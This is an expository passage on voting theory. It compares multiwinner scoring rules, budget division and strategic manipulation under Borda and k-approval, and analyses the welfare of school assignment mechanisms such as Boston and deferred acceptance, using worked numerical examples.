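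Plurality elects a, the last choice of the two smaller shareholders. If each shareholder's points count in proportion to their votes, the Borda count elects d with 245 points to c's 230. Every shareholder ranks d second or third. 2-approval elects c, which is approved by shareholders with 55% of the votes, compared with 45% each for a and d. The largest shareholder gets its first choice under plurality, its second under the Borda count and its fourth under 2-approval.

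Approval voting has no fixed tendency in these cases, because voters choose how many candidates to approve. Barbaro notes that it can help a polarizing candidate more than plurality does. Suppose 45 voters rank A, B, C; 35 rank B, C, A; and 20 moderates rank B, A, C. B wins under plurality, 55 to 45. If the moderates approve both B and A while everyone else approves one candidate, A wins, 65 to 55.

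### Electing several winners

A single winner can't represent every group, but a committee can. Elkind, Faliszewski and colleagues (2015), in *Properties of Multiwinner Voting Rules*, compare ten rules for electing one, including these:

- k-Borda gives the seats to the candidates with the highest Borda scores. The k in the name is the committee size, which has nothing to do with the k in k-approval.
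- Bloc voting gives the seats to the candidates with the highest k-approval scores, with k set equal to the committee size.
- The Chamberlin–Courant rule assumes that each voter is represented by the committee member they rank highest. A committee's score is the total Borda points that voters give their own representatives, and the committee with the highest score wins.

Suppose 100 voters are electing a committee of five. Two parties, Red and Blue, have five candidates each. Sixty voters rank every Red candidate above every Blue one, and 40 do the opposite. A proportional result would give Red three seats and Blue two. Under Bloc voting, every Red candidate gets 60 points and every Blue candidate gets 40, so Red takes all five seats.

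When k equals the number of seats, k-approval is called Bloc voting, and it gives a majority every seat if its members all put the same candidates in their top places, one for each seat. *Multiwinner Analogues of Plurality Rule* (2016) treats this guarantee, the fixed-majority criterion, as the defining feature of a multi-seat counterpart of plurality. Of the ten rules Elkind and colleagues compare, only Bloc voting meets it. In a single-winner election, k-approval with k of 2 or more can reject a majority's first choice.

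The result under k-Borda depends on how voters rank the candidates within each party. If all voters agree on the order within both parties, the Red candidates get 700, 600, 500, 400 and 300 Borda points, and the Blue candidates get 600, 500, 400, 300 and 200. The top five are then three Reds and two Blues, which is exactly proportional. If instead every order within each party is equally common, each Red candidate averages 5 points per voter and each Blue candidate averages 4, so Red takes all five seats.

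Even with agreed orders, the proportional result is fragile. If each party ran 25 candidates instead of five, Red would take all the seats.

### How a voter's points are combined

k-Borda and the Chamberlin–Courant rule use the same Borda points but combine them differently. Boratyn and Stolicki (2026), in *Allocation Proportionality of OWA-Based Committee Scoring Rules*, describe a family of committee rules by two lists of numbers, a score vector and a list of combining weights. For each voter, the rule sorts the points of the committee members from highest to lowest. It multiplies the highest by the first weight, the second highest by the second weight and so on, and adds up the products. The committee with the highest total over all voters wins.

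If every weight is 1, a voter's fifth representative counts as much as the first. These weights give k-Borda when used with Borda points and Bloc voting when used with k-approval points, where k is the committee size. The weights 1, 0, 0, ... give the Chamberlin–Courant rule. The weights 1, 1/2, 1/3, ... make each additional representative count less for the same voter. They give Harmonic Borda when used with Borda points and Proportional k-Approval when used with k-approval points.

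Proportional k-Approval elects three Reds and two Blues. Replacing a Blue with a fourth Red would add 60 × 1/4 = 15 points and lose 40 × 1/2 = 20. Replacing a Red with a third Blue would add 40 × 1/3, or about 13, and lose 60 × 1/3 = 20.

| Rule | Points | Combining weights | Red and Blue seats if voters agree on the order within parties | Red and Blue seats if all orders are equally common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
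| k-Borda | Borda | 1, 1, 1, ... | 3 and 2 | 5 and 0 |
| Bloc voting | k-approval | 1, 1, 1, ... | 5 and 0 | 5 and 0 |
| Chamberlin–Courant | Borda | 1, 0, 0, ... | any split with at least one each | 3 and 2 |
| Harmonic Borda | Borda | 1, 1/2, 1/3, ... | 3 and 2 | 3 and 2 |
| Proportional k-Approval | k-approval | 1, 1/2, 1/3, ... | 3 and 2 | 3 and 2 |

The Chamberlin–Courant rule gives both parties at least one seat, but it doesn't always determine how many each gets. If voters agree on the order within each party, a committee with the top Red and the top Blue includes every voter's first choice. The other three members then add nothing to the score, so a committee of four Blues and one Red ties with one of four Reds and one Blue.

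The rule can also leave out a candidate with a proportional share of first choices. In an example by Elkind and colleagues, nine voters fill three seats. Three voters rank d first, two rank a first, two rank b first and two rank c first. The rule elects a, b and c, because each of d's supporters ranks one of them second. Replacing c with d, for example, would leave c's two supporters with no one better than their third choice.

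Adding a seat can remove a winner. Four voters rank the options a, c, b, d; b, c, a, d; a, c, d, b; and b, c, d, a. With one seat, the Chamberlin–Courant rule is the same as the Borda count and elects c, everyone's second choice. With two seats, it elects a and b, which gives every voter their first choice. Bloc voting can also drop a winner, because k changes with the committee size. k-Borda never does, so it is better suited to shortlisting.

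Boratyn and Stolicki measured proportionality in simulated elections with three to ten parties and up to 24 seats per district. In the two models they consider closest to real politics, voters and candidates have positions on a line or a plane, and voters rank candidates by distance. k-Borda was usually the least proportional rule and favoured large parties, as Bloc voting did to a lesser degree. Proportional k-Approval was usually the most proportional. The weights 1, 1/2, 1/3, ... did not ensure proportionality by themselves, since Harmonic Borda, which uses them, could be less proportional than Bloc voting when there were few parties.

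These results also depend on the choice of points. Boratyn and Stolicki compare a party's share of the seats with its share of the points awarded by the rule itself, because rankings have no natural equivalent of a party's vote total. In the Red and Blue election, Red has 60% of the voters and 60% of the 5-approval points, but only 56% of the Borda points. Three seats out of five would therefore match Red's share of the 5-approval points exactly but slightly exceed its share of the Borda points.

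### How often the committee rules agree

Diss, Kamwa and Tlidi (2020), in *On some k-scoring rules for committee elections*, calculated how often the rules elect the same committee in very large electorates, assuming every division of the voters among the rankings is equally likely. They also included two other rules, one that fills the seats with the highest plurality scorers and one that fills them with the highest veto scorers.

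| Rules | Two seats, four candidates | Three seats, six candidates |
|---|---|---|
| k-Borda and Bloc voting | 69% | 51% |
| k-Borda and Chamberlin–Courant | 57% | 33% |
| Bloc voting and Chamberlin–Courant | 45% | 23% |
| All five rules | 15% | 2% |

Two rules that picked committees at random would agree 17% of the time in the first case and 5% in the second. Of the three rules in the table, k-Borda and Bloc voting agree most often, which fits with both adding up a voter's points. This model has no parties, so the figures don't show how often the rules would agree in elections like the one between Red and Blue.

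In an example by Diss and colleagues, 8 of 22 voters rank a first and the other 14 rank a last. The Borda scores are 40 for b, 34 each for c and d, and 24 for a. With two seats, k-Borda elects b along with either c or d, Bloc voting elects b and d, and the Chamberlin–Courant rule elects a and b. A candidate who would be a polarizing choice for a single office can still represent part of the electorate well.

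### Splitting a budget

Rankings can also be used to divide a budget. In *Portioning using ordinal preferences*, Airiau, Aziz and colleagues (2023) treat the points a voter's ranking gives each option as that voter's utilities. An option that gets 30% of the money adds 30% of its points to the voter's utility. The rule then chooses the division that is best by some measure of welfare.

Suppose a budget is divided between options a and b, and 60 voters prefer a while 40 prefer b. With two options, the Borda count and 1-approval both give 1 point for first place and 0 for second, so any difference in the result comes from how the rule combines the voters' utilities. Maximizing the sum of utilities gives all the money to a. Maximizing the lowest utility gives each option half, however many voters are on each side. Maximizing the product, known as Nash welfare, gives a 60% and b 40%. If a gets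 a share r, the product is r⁶⁰(1 − r)⁴⁰, which is highest at r = 0.6.

With more options, the points also matter. In another example by Airiau and colleagues, five employees divide a company's donation among five charities. Three rank them a, b, c, d, e; one ranks them e, b, c, d, a; and one ranks them c, a, e, d, b. The Borda totals are 15 for a, 12 each for b and c, 6 for e and 5 for d.

Maximizing the sum of Borda points gives all the money to a, which one employee ranks last. Dividing the money in proportion to the Borda totals avoids that, but gives 10% to d even though everyone prefers c to d. Maximizing the lowest utility gives every employee an average of at least 2.4 points. Maximizing the product of utilities gives a almost half the money, because three employees rank it first.

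If the points come from 2-approval, a and b tie with 4 points each, so maximizing the sum allows any division between them, including giving everything to one. Maximizing the product gives half to each. With plurality points, maximizing the product gives 60% to a and 20% each to c and e, the same division as if each employee had given a fifth of the money to their favourite.

Airiau and colleagues prove that maximizing the product protects groups whichever score vector is used. If a group with 40% of the voters took 40% of the money and spent it separately, no way of spending it would be certain to make every member better off than under the chosen division. The guarantee is fairly weak, because an improvement counts as certain only if the member would be better off under every set of utilities that fits their ranking.

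Proportionality is also possible when the result is a complete ranking. Lederer (2025), in *Proportional Representation in Rank Aggregation*, considers combining two opposite rankings weighted 51% and 49%, as a travel website might when a user cares about both price and ratings. Most standard rules, including the Borda count, return the ranking with the larger weight.

Lederer's Proportional Sequential Borda rule puts the Borda winner first, removes it, and lowers the weight of each input ranking in proportion to how much it contributed to the winner's score. It then repeats this with the remaining options. If the 51% ranking is A, B, C and the 49% ranking is C, B, A, the rule puts A first. This lowers the weight of the 51% ranking, so C comes second and B last. The result agrees with the 51% ranking on two of the three pairs and with the 49% ranking on the third.

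## Strategic voting under each rule

The welfare and fairness results so far assume that voters report their true rankings, but a voter can sometimes get a better outcome by reporting a false ranking. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that this can happen under any rule that always picks a single winner from the rankings without using chance, if at least three options can win and no voter is a dictator.

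False ballots mostly take two forms. In burying, a voter ranks a strong rival below its place in their true preferences. In compromising, a voter raises an acceptable option above a favourite who can't win.

### Where a false ballot pays

Under the Borda count with m options, a voter who ranks X directly above Y can increase X's lead over Y from one point to m−1 points by putting X first and Y last. With ten options, this false ballot gains X eight points on Y. Under k-approval, a ballot can give X a lead of at most one point over Y, so a false ballot gains one point if the voter's true ranking puts X and Y on the same side of the cutoff, and nothing otherwise.

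In the 17-voter profile, C wins the Borda count with 20 points to 18 for A and 13 for B. The four voters who rank A, C, B would prefer A to win. If three of them bury C by reporting A, B, C, then C falls to 17, B rises to 16 and A wins with 18. The five voters who rank A, B, C can't help A further, because they already put A first and C last.

Under 2-approval, B wins with 13 points to 12 for C and 9 for A. The eight voters who rank the candidates C, B, A want C to win. If two of them report C, A, B instead, B falls to 11, A rises to 11 and C wins with 12. This tactic is riskier than the one in the Borda example because every point taken from B goes to A, whom these voters like least, and if four of them use it, A wins with 13.

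Under plurality, no group can gain in this profile, because A is already the favourite of a majority.

Compromising can help voters under plurality. In Borda's example of 21 voters, A wins with 8 votes to 7 for B and 6 for C, but if two of the six voters who rank C, B, A vote for B instead, B wins by 9 to 8. *Asymptotics of the minimum manipulating coalition size for positional voting rules* (Pritchard and Wilson, 2009) gives an example where compromising also helps under the Borda count. Two voters rank A, C, B; two rank A, B, C; three rank B, C, A; and one ranks C, A, B. A wins with 9 points to 8 for B and 7 for C. The three voters who rank B, C, A cannot help B any further, but they can make C win with 10 points if they all report C, B, A.

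### How often manipulation is possible

Pathak and Sönmez developed a way to compare the manipulability of school admissions mechanisms without assuming how likely each profile is. They call one mechanism more manipulable than another if someone can manipulate the first at every profile where someone can manipulate the second. Teplova and Ianovski's *Comparing the Manipulability of Approval Voting and Borda* applies this definition to voting and finds that it never makes one form of k-approval more manipulable than another.

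Whether a single voter can gain by misreporting a ranking depends on the other voters' rankings as well as the rule. Both examples below have three options and 21 voters, with ties going to B. If everyone ranks A, B, C, plurality elects A and nobody has a reason to misreport. Under 2-approval, A and B tie and B wins, so a single voter can elect A by reporting A, C, B. In Borda's example, one voter who ranks C, B, A can make B win under plurality by voting for B, which creates a tie. Under 2-approval, B already wins by eight points, and no single voter can change the result.

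Teplova and Ianovski also studied truncated Borda rules, which give k points for first place, k−1 for second and so on down to 1 for place k, and none below that. The test orders these rules by manipulability only when there are two voters. A rule that scores more places is then more manipulable than one that scores fewer, unless the first is the full Borda count. They conclude that the test does not meaningfully distinguish between the rules.

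Estimating how often voters can manipulate a rule requires a model of the electorate. *The vulnerability of four social choice functions to coalitional manipulation of preferences* (1994) analyzes plurality and veto with three options. In very large electorates, when every division of the voters among the rankings is equally likely, some coalition can manipulate plurality in 7/24 of elections (29%) and veto in 14/27 (52%). The figure for the Borda count is about 50%. Plurality can be manipulated less often because lopsided electorates are common in this model, and an option that a majority ranks first can't lose under plurality.

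Under impartial culture, large elections are nearly tied, so a small coalition is almost always enough. Pritchard and Wilson therefore measured how many voters it needs. Under k-approval, with k no higher than m−2, each member closes the gap between the winner and the runner-up by one point, so the coalition must be as large as the winner's lead. Under the Borda count, each member can close it by m−2 points. Their formulas give these average coalition sizes for 10,000 voters:

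| Number of options | Plurality | k-approval, k = half the options (rounded down) | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 49 | 49 | 85 |
| 4 | 37 | 42 | 47 |
| 5 | 30 | 37 | 35 |
| 6 | 26 | 34 | 29 |
| 10 | 17 | 28 | 20 |

The Borda count is the hardest of these rules to manipulate with three or four options, but with five, k-approval with an intermediate k is harder. Under veto with three options, the points a coalition takes from the winner all go to the third option, so the coalition can succeed only if the runner-up's score is above average, which happens in half of these elections.

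Pritchard and Wilson chose impartial culture because it produces close elections, so we can infer little from their coalition sizes about elections with a clear winner. They also assume that no other voters react to the coalition.

Even when a manipulation exists, voters may not notice it. A manipulation is obvious if its best possible result is better than an honest ballot's best, or its worst is better than an honest ballot's worst. According to *Obvious Manipulability of Voting Rules* (2021), k-approval with m options has obvious manipulations only if the number of voters is at most (m−2)/(m−k). With ten options, they can exist only with eight or fewer voters under veto (k = 9), only with a single voter under 5-approval, and never under plurality.

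### How hard it is to find the right ballots

Under any scoring rule, a single voter who knows how everyone else will vote needs to test only one ballot to see if they can elect an option they prefer to the current winner. If that ballot fails, every other ballot fails too. In the ballot Teplova and Ianovski describe, the voter ranks the options they prefer to the current winner at the top, starting with the one that has the most points from other voters. The remaining options, including the current winner, go at the bottom, with the strongest last.

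A coalition has to coordinate its votes, which is easy under k-approval. Suppose t voters want to elect X, and ties go to X. They all approve X, bringing its total to T, and must give t(k−1) more points to other candidates. A rival with s points from the other voters can receive up to T − s of these without passing X, but never more than t. X can win if no rival already has more than T points and these maximums add up to at least t(k−1). For the eight voters who rank C, B, A, under 2-approval, T is 12 and there are 8 points to place. A can receive 3 and B can receive 7, for a total of 10, so C can win.

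Under the Borda count, each member of the coalition must give the rivals m−2, m−3, ..., 0 points, using each number exactly once. The coalition needs to distribute these points without exceeding any rival's allowance. *Complexity of and Algorithms for Borda Manipulation* (2011) proves that deciding whether this is possible is NP-hard even with two manipulators, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the election.

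NP-hardness gives the Borda count only limited protection because, as Teplova and Ianovski point out, a problem can be hard in the worst case and easy in practice. *New Complexity Results on Coalitional Manipulation of Borda* (2020) reports experiments in which two simple algorithms, borrowed from packing and scheduling problems, found manipulations so well that the hardness offered very little defence. The difficulty also depends on having many options, since with three, a coalition has only six possible rankings to divide its members among.

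### When everyone votes strategically

Other voters can respond to a manipulation. In the 17-voter profile, after three A, C, B voters bury C, the C, B, A voters face a victory for A, their last choice. Three of them can prevent it by compromising on B. That starts a cycle:

| Borda ballots | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone votes honestly | 18 | 13 | 20 | C |
| Three A, C, B voters report A, B, C | 18 | 16 | 17 | A |
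| Three C, B, A voters also report B, C, A | 18 | 19 | 14 | B |
| The three A, C, B voters return to honesty | 18 | 16 | 17 | A |
| The three C, B, A voters return to honesty | 18 | 13 | 20 | C |

Each group gains from its own move. In the third row, the Borda count elects B, the Condorcet loser, which cannot happen when all ballots are honest.

Reyhani and Wilson, in *Best Reply Dynamics for Scoring Rules*, studied voters who repeatedly switch to their best reply without forming coalitions. With suitable restrictions on the switches, voters always stop switching eventually under plurality and veto. With three options, they can keep switching forever under every other scoring rule, including the Borda count.

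Myerson's *Theoretical comparisons of electoral systems* (1999) starts from the point that a ballot matters only in a close race. A strategic voter therefore ranks the serious contender they prefer first, the one they dislike last and everyone else in between. Under plurality, candidates who don't seem serious lose votes, which confirms the impression. The result is an equilibrium, meaning that no voter wants to switch. Under veto, those candidates gain, because voters cast their one negative vote against a serious contender.

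Myerson's example has two left-wing parties, L1 and L2, and two right-wing parties, R1 and R2. Half the voters lean left and half lean right. L1 and R1 are corrupt, and every voter prefers the clean party with the same policy.

- Under plurality, if voters expect a race between L1 and R1, nobody wants to waste a vote on a clean party, and a corrupt one wins.
- Under veto, if voters expect a race between L2 and R2, they all vote against one of the clean parties. The corrupt parties get no negative votes, and one of them wins.
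- Under the Borda count, the same expectation puts the clean parties first and last on every ballot and the corrupt ones in between. Each clean party averages 1.5 points per voter, and so does each corrupt one.

The Borda count produces this tie only when voters split evenly between left and right. If 55% leaned left, L2 would win with 165 points per 100 voters to L1's 155. But whenever L2 and R2 are close, the corrupt parties are close too, so voters can't safely ignore them. 2-approval has the same problem because it makes voters approve a second party. If left-wing voters approve L2 and L1, right-wing voters approve R2 and R1, and the two groups are equal in size, all four parties tie. Approval voting avoids this because voters can approve only their side's clean party.

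In *Comparison of scoring rules in Poisson voting games* (2002), Myerson found that with three candidates, plurality can have equilibria in which voters disregard a candidate whom everyone likes. Under veto, voters may have to take seriously a candidate whom everyone dislikes.

*Scoring Rules and Implementation in Iteratively Undominated Strategies* (Basteck) analyses three-candidate elections in which voters discard any ballot that never does better than some other ballot and sometimes does worse, then repeat the step, knowing that the others have done the same. Among scoring rules, only the Borda count then guarantees both that a unanimous favourite wins and that, if everyone ranks the same option last, the majority decides between the other two. Veto does not guarantee the first even with two voters who both rank A first, B second and C third. To elect A outright, one must vote against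 B and the other against C, but they have no way of knowing who should do which.

Candidates may also adapt to the rule. Myerson presents a result by Gary Cox for candidates who choose between two policies when voters consider all of them serious contenders. Suppose every candidate backs the same policy and one switches to the other, which a share Q of voters prefers. With points rescaled to run from 1 to 0, the switcher averages Q points per voter and loses if Q is below the average score, which is 1/2 under the Borda count and k/m under k-approval with m candidates. With ten candidates, all of them can back one policy even if almost 30% of voters prefer the other under 3-approval, or almost 90% under veto. Under the Borda count, or k-approval with k equal to half the number of candidates, they can't all back a policy that a majority opposes, because a candidate who switched would win.

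### What happens to the welfare and fairness results

The welfare theorems can hold under strategic voting if voters know nothing about each other's preferences. Kim (2013) showed that when options are symmetric beforehand and utilities are private, voters have no incentive to lie under essentially any efficient rule based on rankings. A voter who thinks every pair of options is equally likely to be in a close race has no reason to bury any particular option. Apesteguia and colleagues found the best points for each distribution of utilities under similar assumptions, so their results don't depend on voters being naive. Giles and Postl, in *Equilibrium and effectiveness of two-parameter scoring rules*, similarly found that all symmetric equilibria are sincere in a three-option model with private utilities.

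Opinion polls break that symmetry by telling voters which races are close. Durand, Macé and Núñez (2023), in *Voter coordination in elections*, simulated large three-candidate elections in which voters repeatedly adjust to polls. When there was a Condorcet winner, plurality elected it 66.1% of the time, 2-approval 49.5% and approval voting 99.96%. With honest voters and the same distribution of preferences, plurality elects it 88.1% of the time and 2-approval 63.0%. The drop under plurality depends on the random poll that starts each simulated campaign. A third of the time, this poll leaves the Condorcet winner out of the top two, and strategic voters never return to it. Under 2-approval, almost none of these elections has an equilibrium, because so few people vote against the candidate outside the expected close race that it overtakes both contenders. The simulations did not include the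 Borda count.

In their simulations, strategic voting also removed the guarantee that each rule does best by its own scoring. Approval voting gave more people their first choice than plurality did, and more people one of their top two choices than 2-approval did.

Strategic voting can also let a majority elect its favourite under the Borda count when honest voting would not. In Maskin's example, 55 voters rank Y > X > Z, 45 rank X > Z > Y, and X wins. If 36 of the 55 instead report Y > Z > X, Y wins with 110 points to 109 for X and 81 for Z. Any majority that coordinates well enough can elect its favourite under the Borda count, whatever the other voters do. Under k-approval with m options, a group needs more than a share k/m of the voters to guarantee its favourite's victory. That share is two-thirds for 2-approval with three options, so the 55 voters can't elect Y. The Borda count's protection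 of minorities therefore depends partly on majorities voting honestly or failing to coordinate.

Manipulation has mixed effects in the 17-voter profile. Burying C under the Borda count elects the Condorcet winner A, but lowers true Borda welfare from 20 points to 18 and spreads satisfaction less evenly. Burying B under 2-approval replaces the Condorcet loser with C and raises Borda welfare from 13 to 20, but again spreads satisfaction less evenly. False ballots also distort welfare estimates based on them. After three voters bury C, A leads C by 18 points to 17 on the Borda ballots, although C leads by 20 to 18 under the true rankings.

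## Welfare comparisons of assignment mechanisms

Points can also measure the welfare of outcomes that were not chosen by a scoring rule. An assignment mechanism uses agents' rankings of items to give each agent one item, such as a school place for each pupil, a flat for each tenant or a shift for each nurse. The points for the rank of an agent's item again serve as the agent's imputed utility, and the assignment's welfare is the total over all agents.

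Several familiar statistics on school assignment are k-approval or Borda scores. The share of pupils who get their first choice is average 1-approval welfare, and the share who get one of their top three is average 3-approval welfare. With n schools, a pupil who gets their rth choice earns n − r Borda points, so average Borda welfare is n minus the average rank. England's Department for Education has published the first-choice share every year since 2014, as Ortega (2025) notes in *A Note on the Strategic Vulnerability of the Boston Mechanism*, while academics also widely use average rank. According to *Rules, Choice, and Chance* (2026), most studies of school assignment rely on a few measures, mainly the share of pupils without a place and the share with a top-ranked one.

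### Four mechanisms on one example

Mennle and Seuken (2014), in *Trade-offs in School Choice*, use an example with four pupils and four schools that have one seat each.

| Pupil | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | b | c | d |
| 2 | a | c | b | d |
| 3 | a | c | b | d |
| 4 | b | a | c | d |

Suppose that the pupils report their true rankings and that every school breaks ties in the order 2, 1, 3, 4.

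Under serial dictatorship, the pupils choose in that order, and each takes their favourite school that still has a seat. Pupil 2 takes a, pupil 1 takes b, pupil 3 takes c and pupil 4 is left with d.

The naive Boston mechanism, or immediate acceptance, works in rounds. In round r, every pupil without a seat applies to their rth choice. If the school has a free seat, the applicant who comes earliest in the order gets it permanently. In round 1, pupils 1, 2 and 3 apply to a, and pupil 2 gets it. Pupil 4 gets b without competition. In round 2, pupil 3 gets c, and pupil 1 wastes an application on b, which is already full. Pupil 1 wastes another on c in round 3 and ends up at d.

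The adaptive Boston mechanism lets pupils skip full schools. In Freiburg, Germany, for instance, rejected applicants receive a list of the schools that still have seats and choose one for the next round. In the earlier example, round 1 is unchanged. In round 2, pupils 1 and 3 both apply to c, and pupil 1 gets it because of the tie-break order. Pupil 3 goes to d.

Under deferred acceptance, schools accept applicants provisionally, and a later applicant with higher priority can displace an earlier one. Pupil 4 holds b after round 1 but loses it in round 2, when pupil 1 applies. Pupils 2 and 3 then keep pupil 4 out of a and c, so pupil 4 ends up at d. Serial dictatorship produces the same assignment. Lo and Wilson (2017), in *New algorithms for matching problems*, prove that the two mechanisms always agree when all schools use the same priority order. The first pupil in the order can never lose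 a seat, the second can lose one only to the first, and so on. When schools' priority orders differ, the two mechanisms can produce different assignments.

| Mechanism | Schools of pupils 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1-approval | 2-approval | 3-approval | Borda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serial dictatorship, deferred acceptance | b, a, c, d | 1 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Naive Boston | d, a, c, b | 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Adaptive Boston | c, a, d, b | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 |

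Adaptive Boston gives more people their first choice than serial dictatorship does, but fewer people one of their top two choices, and the two mechanisms tie on Borda points. Naive Boston's 8 Borda points are the most any assignment could achieve here, because only a and b are anybody's first choice and somebody has to go to d, which everyone ranks last.

The tie-break order also affects the comparison. Averaged over all 24 possible orders, Borda welfare is 8 for naive Boston, 7.67 for adaptive Boston and 7.33 for serial dictatorship. Adaptive Boston now has a higher Borda score than serial dictatorship, and both give an average of 2.67 pupils one of their top two choices.

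Under the probabilistic serial mechanism, all agents "eat" their favourite remaining item at the same speed, and the share of each item an agent eats is their probability of getting it. In the example, this gives an expected 7.5 Borda points.

Yankee Swap is based on a party game. Agents join one at a time, and each takes a free item or steals one from another agent, who then does the same. A round ends when somebody takes a free item, and nobody may hold the same item twice in one round. The result can be wasteful. If two agents rank the items a, b, c and a third ranks them b, a, c, the third always ends up with a and one of the others with b. Yankee Swap with trading adds a final stage in which agents exchange items whenever everyone in the exchange gains, so the third agent would trade a for b.

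### Welfare with very many agents

Pritchard and Wilson (2022), in *Asymptotic Welfare Performance of Boston Assignment Algorithms*, calculated welfare as the number of agents and items, n, grows very large. They assumed impartial culture, truthful reports and a single tie-break order.

In the first round of either Boston mechanism, an item attracts no bid with probability (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which approaches 1/e, or 0.368. The other 63.2% of items go to agents who rank them first. In later rounds of naive Boston, many agents bid for items that are already taken. If a share ω of agents is unassigned when a round starts, a free item attracts no bid with probability of about e^(−ω), so a share of about ωe^(−ω) is unassigned when the round ends. The unassigned share is therefore about 0.368 after the first round, 0.255 after the second and 0.197 after the third.

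Under serial dictatorship, when a share θ of the other agents have already chosen, each of an agent's top choices is taken with probability θ, and all of their top k choices are taken with probability θᵏ. The average of θᵏ over every position in the order is 1/(k+1), so a share k/(k+1) of the agents get one of their top k choices.

| Mechanism | 1-approval | 2-approval | 3-approval | Normalized Borda |
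|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Boston | 0.632 | 0.745 | 0.803 | 1 |
| Adaptive Boston | 0.632 | 0.718 | 0.776 | 1 |
| Serial dictatorship | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.750 | 1 |

Adaptive Boston falls behind naive Boston in the second round because an agent whose second choice is already assigned can apply for their third choice immediately and take it from an agent who ranks it second.

Naive Boston's lead over serial dictatorship falls from 13 percentage points at k = 1 to 5 at k = 3 and about 1 at k = 10 (92.0% against 90.9%). Pritchard and Wilson conclude that Boston's welfare advantage is rather small. The mechanisms differ much more in order bias, the largest gap in expected utility between two positions in the tie-break order.

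In the limit, all three mechanisms have the same normalized Borda welfare. Normalizing rescales the points to run from 1 for first place to 0 for last, so the sth choice is worth (n − s)/(n − 1). A third choice is worth 0.78 with 10 items and 0.9998 with 10,000, where even a hundredth choice is worth 0.99. Under impartial culture, agents rarely want the same things, so all three mechanisms give most agents one of their first few choices. In the limit, this scores the same as giving everyone their first choice. Pritchard and Wilson attribute the result to the normalization.

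k-approval has the same problem if k grows with the number of items. Under serial dictatorship with 10,000 agents, 99% get a choice in their top 1%, which leaves almost no room for another mechanism to do better.

These comparisons also depend on the assumption of impartial culture. If all agents had the same ranking, every mechanism would give one agent their first choice, one their second, and so on, so average normalized Borda welfare would be 1/2 and k-approval welfare k/n. Pritchard and Wilson cite simulations with moderately similar rankings, in which all mechanisms do worse than under impartial culture, but naive Boston still beats adaptive Boston, which beats serial dictatorship.

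### Average rank

Average rank uses the same information as Borda welfare but is not rescaled to run from 0 to 1. *Asymptotic Equivalence of Immediate and Deferred Acceptance* (Ortega, July 2026) proves that, with impartial culture and truthful reports, average rank grows like the natural logarithm of n under both naive Boston and deferred acceptance, so the ratio between their average ranks approaches 1.

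The proof works by counting applications. A pupil who gets their rth choice has made exactly r applications, so average rank is the total number of applications divided by n. With one seat per school, both mechanisms continue until every school has received an application. If each application went to a random school, the expected total would be n(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n), or roughly n log n, the same as the expected number of cereal boxes someone must buy to collect all n coupons. Pupils never apply to the same school twice, but Ortega shows that this saves only a negligible share of the applications when n is large. Average rank also grows like log n under adaptive Boston.

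In Ortega's simulations of a market of realistic size, with 10,000 pupils and 10,000 schools, the average rank is 8.44 under naive Boston, 13% lower than the 9.74 under deferred acceptance. If the gap stayed at 1.3 places, the two averages would come within 5% of each other only in a market of about 100 billion pupils.

Normalized Borda welfare is 1 − (average rank − 1)/(n − 1), so the same simulations give 0.99926 for naive Boston and 0.99913 for deferred acceptance. This small difference of 0.00013 amounts to 13,000 places on the pupils' lists. Naive Boston's shortfall from a perfect score is 15% smaller than that of deferred acceptance.

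Much of naive Boston's lead over deferred acceptance comes from the priorities. Ortega gave each school its own random priority order. With one common order, deferred acceptance is the same as serial dictatorship, and Pritchard and Wilson's exact formula for serial dictatorship gives an average rank of 8.79. Naive Boston's average doesn't depend on the priorities. In any round, all the pupils still waiting have tried the same number of schools, all now full, so which pupils are waiting doesn't affect the average. Its lead is 0.35 places with a common order and 1.30 with separate orders.

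Pritchard and Wilson had conjectured from simulations that average rank grows like c log n under the Boston mechanisms, with a smaller constant c than under serial dictatorship. Ortega's theorem refutes this, since the constant is 1 in each case. The k-approval limits could not settle the question because a few agents with very poor outcomes have a large effect on the average. Under serial dictatorship with 10,000 agents, only 1% miss all of their top 100 choices, but the places they fall beyond the hundredth account for 3.6 of the average rank of 8.79. 3-approval doesn't measure this effect because it gives a fourth choice and a five-thousandth choice the same score.

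The theorem is less informative about actual school systems, which have a few schools with many seats each. Ortega extends it to schools with q seats each, where average rank grows like (log m)/q for m schools. For 50 schools with 100 seats each, that formula gives 0.04, but an average rank cannot be below 1, so the limit applies only to far larger numbers of schools.

All these averages could be much lower. Nikzad (2022), in *Rank-optimal assignments in uniform markets*, proved that under impartial culture some assignment keeps the average rank below a fixed limit, however large the market becomes.

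### Borda points against first choices

With few agents, the choice of points can change which mechanism comes out best. In *Average-case comparison of random assignment algorithms*, Lo and Wilson measured Borda efficiency, a mechanism's Borda welfare as a share of the highest possible for that profile, for every profile with three and four agents. The table gives averages under impartial culture, with random tie-breaking. The last column comes from counting first choices in all 216 profiles with three agents.

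| Mechanism | Borda efficiency, four agents | Borda efficiency, three agents | Share getting first choice, three agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yankee Swap with trading | 0.984 | 0.993 | 0.657 |
| Naive Boston | 0.964 | 0.975 | 0.704 |
| Adaptive Boston | 0.962 | 0.975 | 0.704 |
| Probabilistic serial | 0.955 | 0.966 | 0.657 |
| Random serial dictatorship | 0.953 | 0.968 | 0.667 |
| Yankee Swap without trading | 0.940 | 0.955 | 0.565 |

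Yankee Swap with trading has the highest Borda efficiency, but the Boston mechanisms give more agents their first choice. Lo and Wilson report both results for three and four agents, adding that probabilistic serial and random serial dictatorship also beat "YS" on first choices. In their tables, YS is Yankee Swap without trading, so that comparison excludes the version with trading. With three agents, the version with trading ties with probabilistic serial on first choices and falls slightly behind random serial dictatorship.

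No mechanism can give more agents their first choice than naive Boston, because it assigns every item that somebody ranks first to an agent who ranks it first. Comparing mechanisms by first choices therefore scores naive Boston on the quantity it maximizes, as also happens in comparisons of voting rules.

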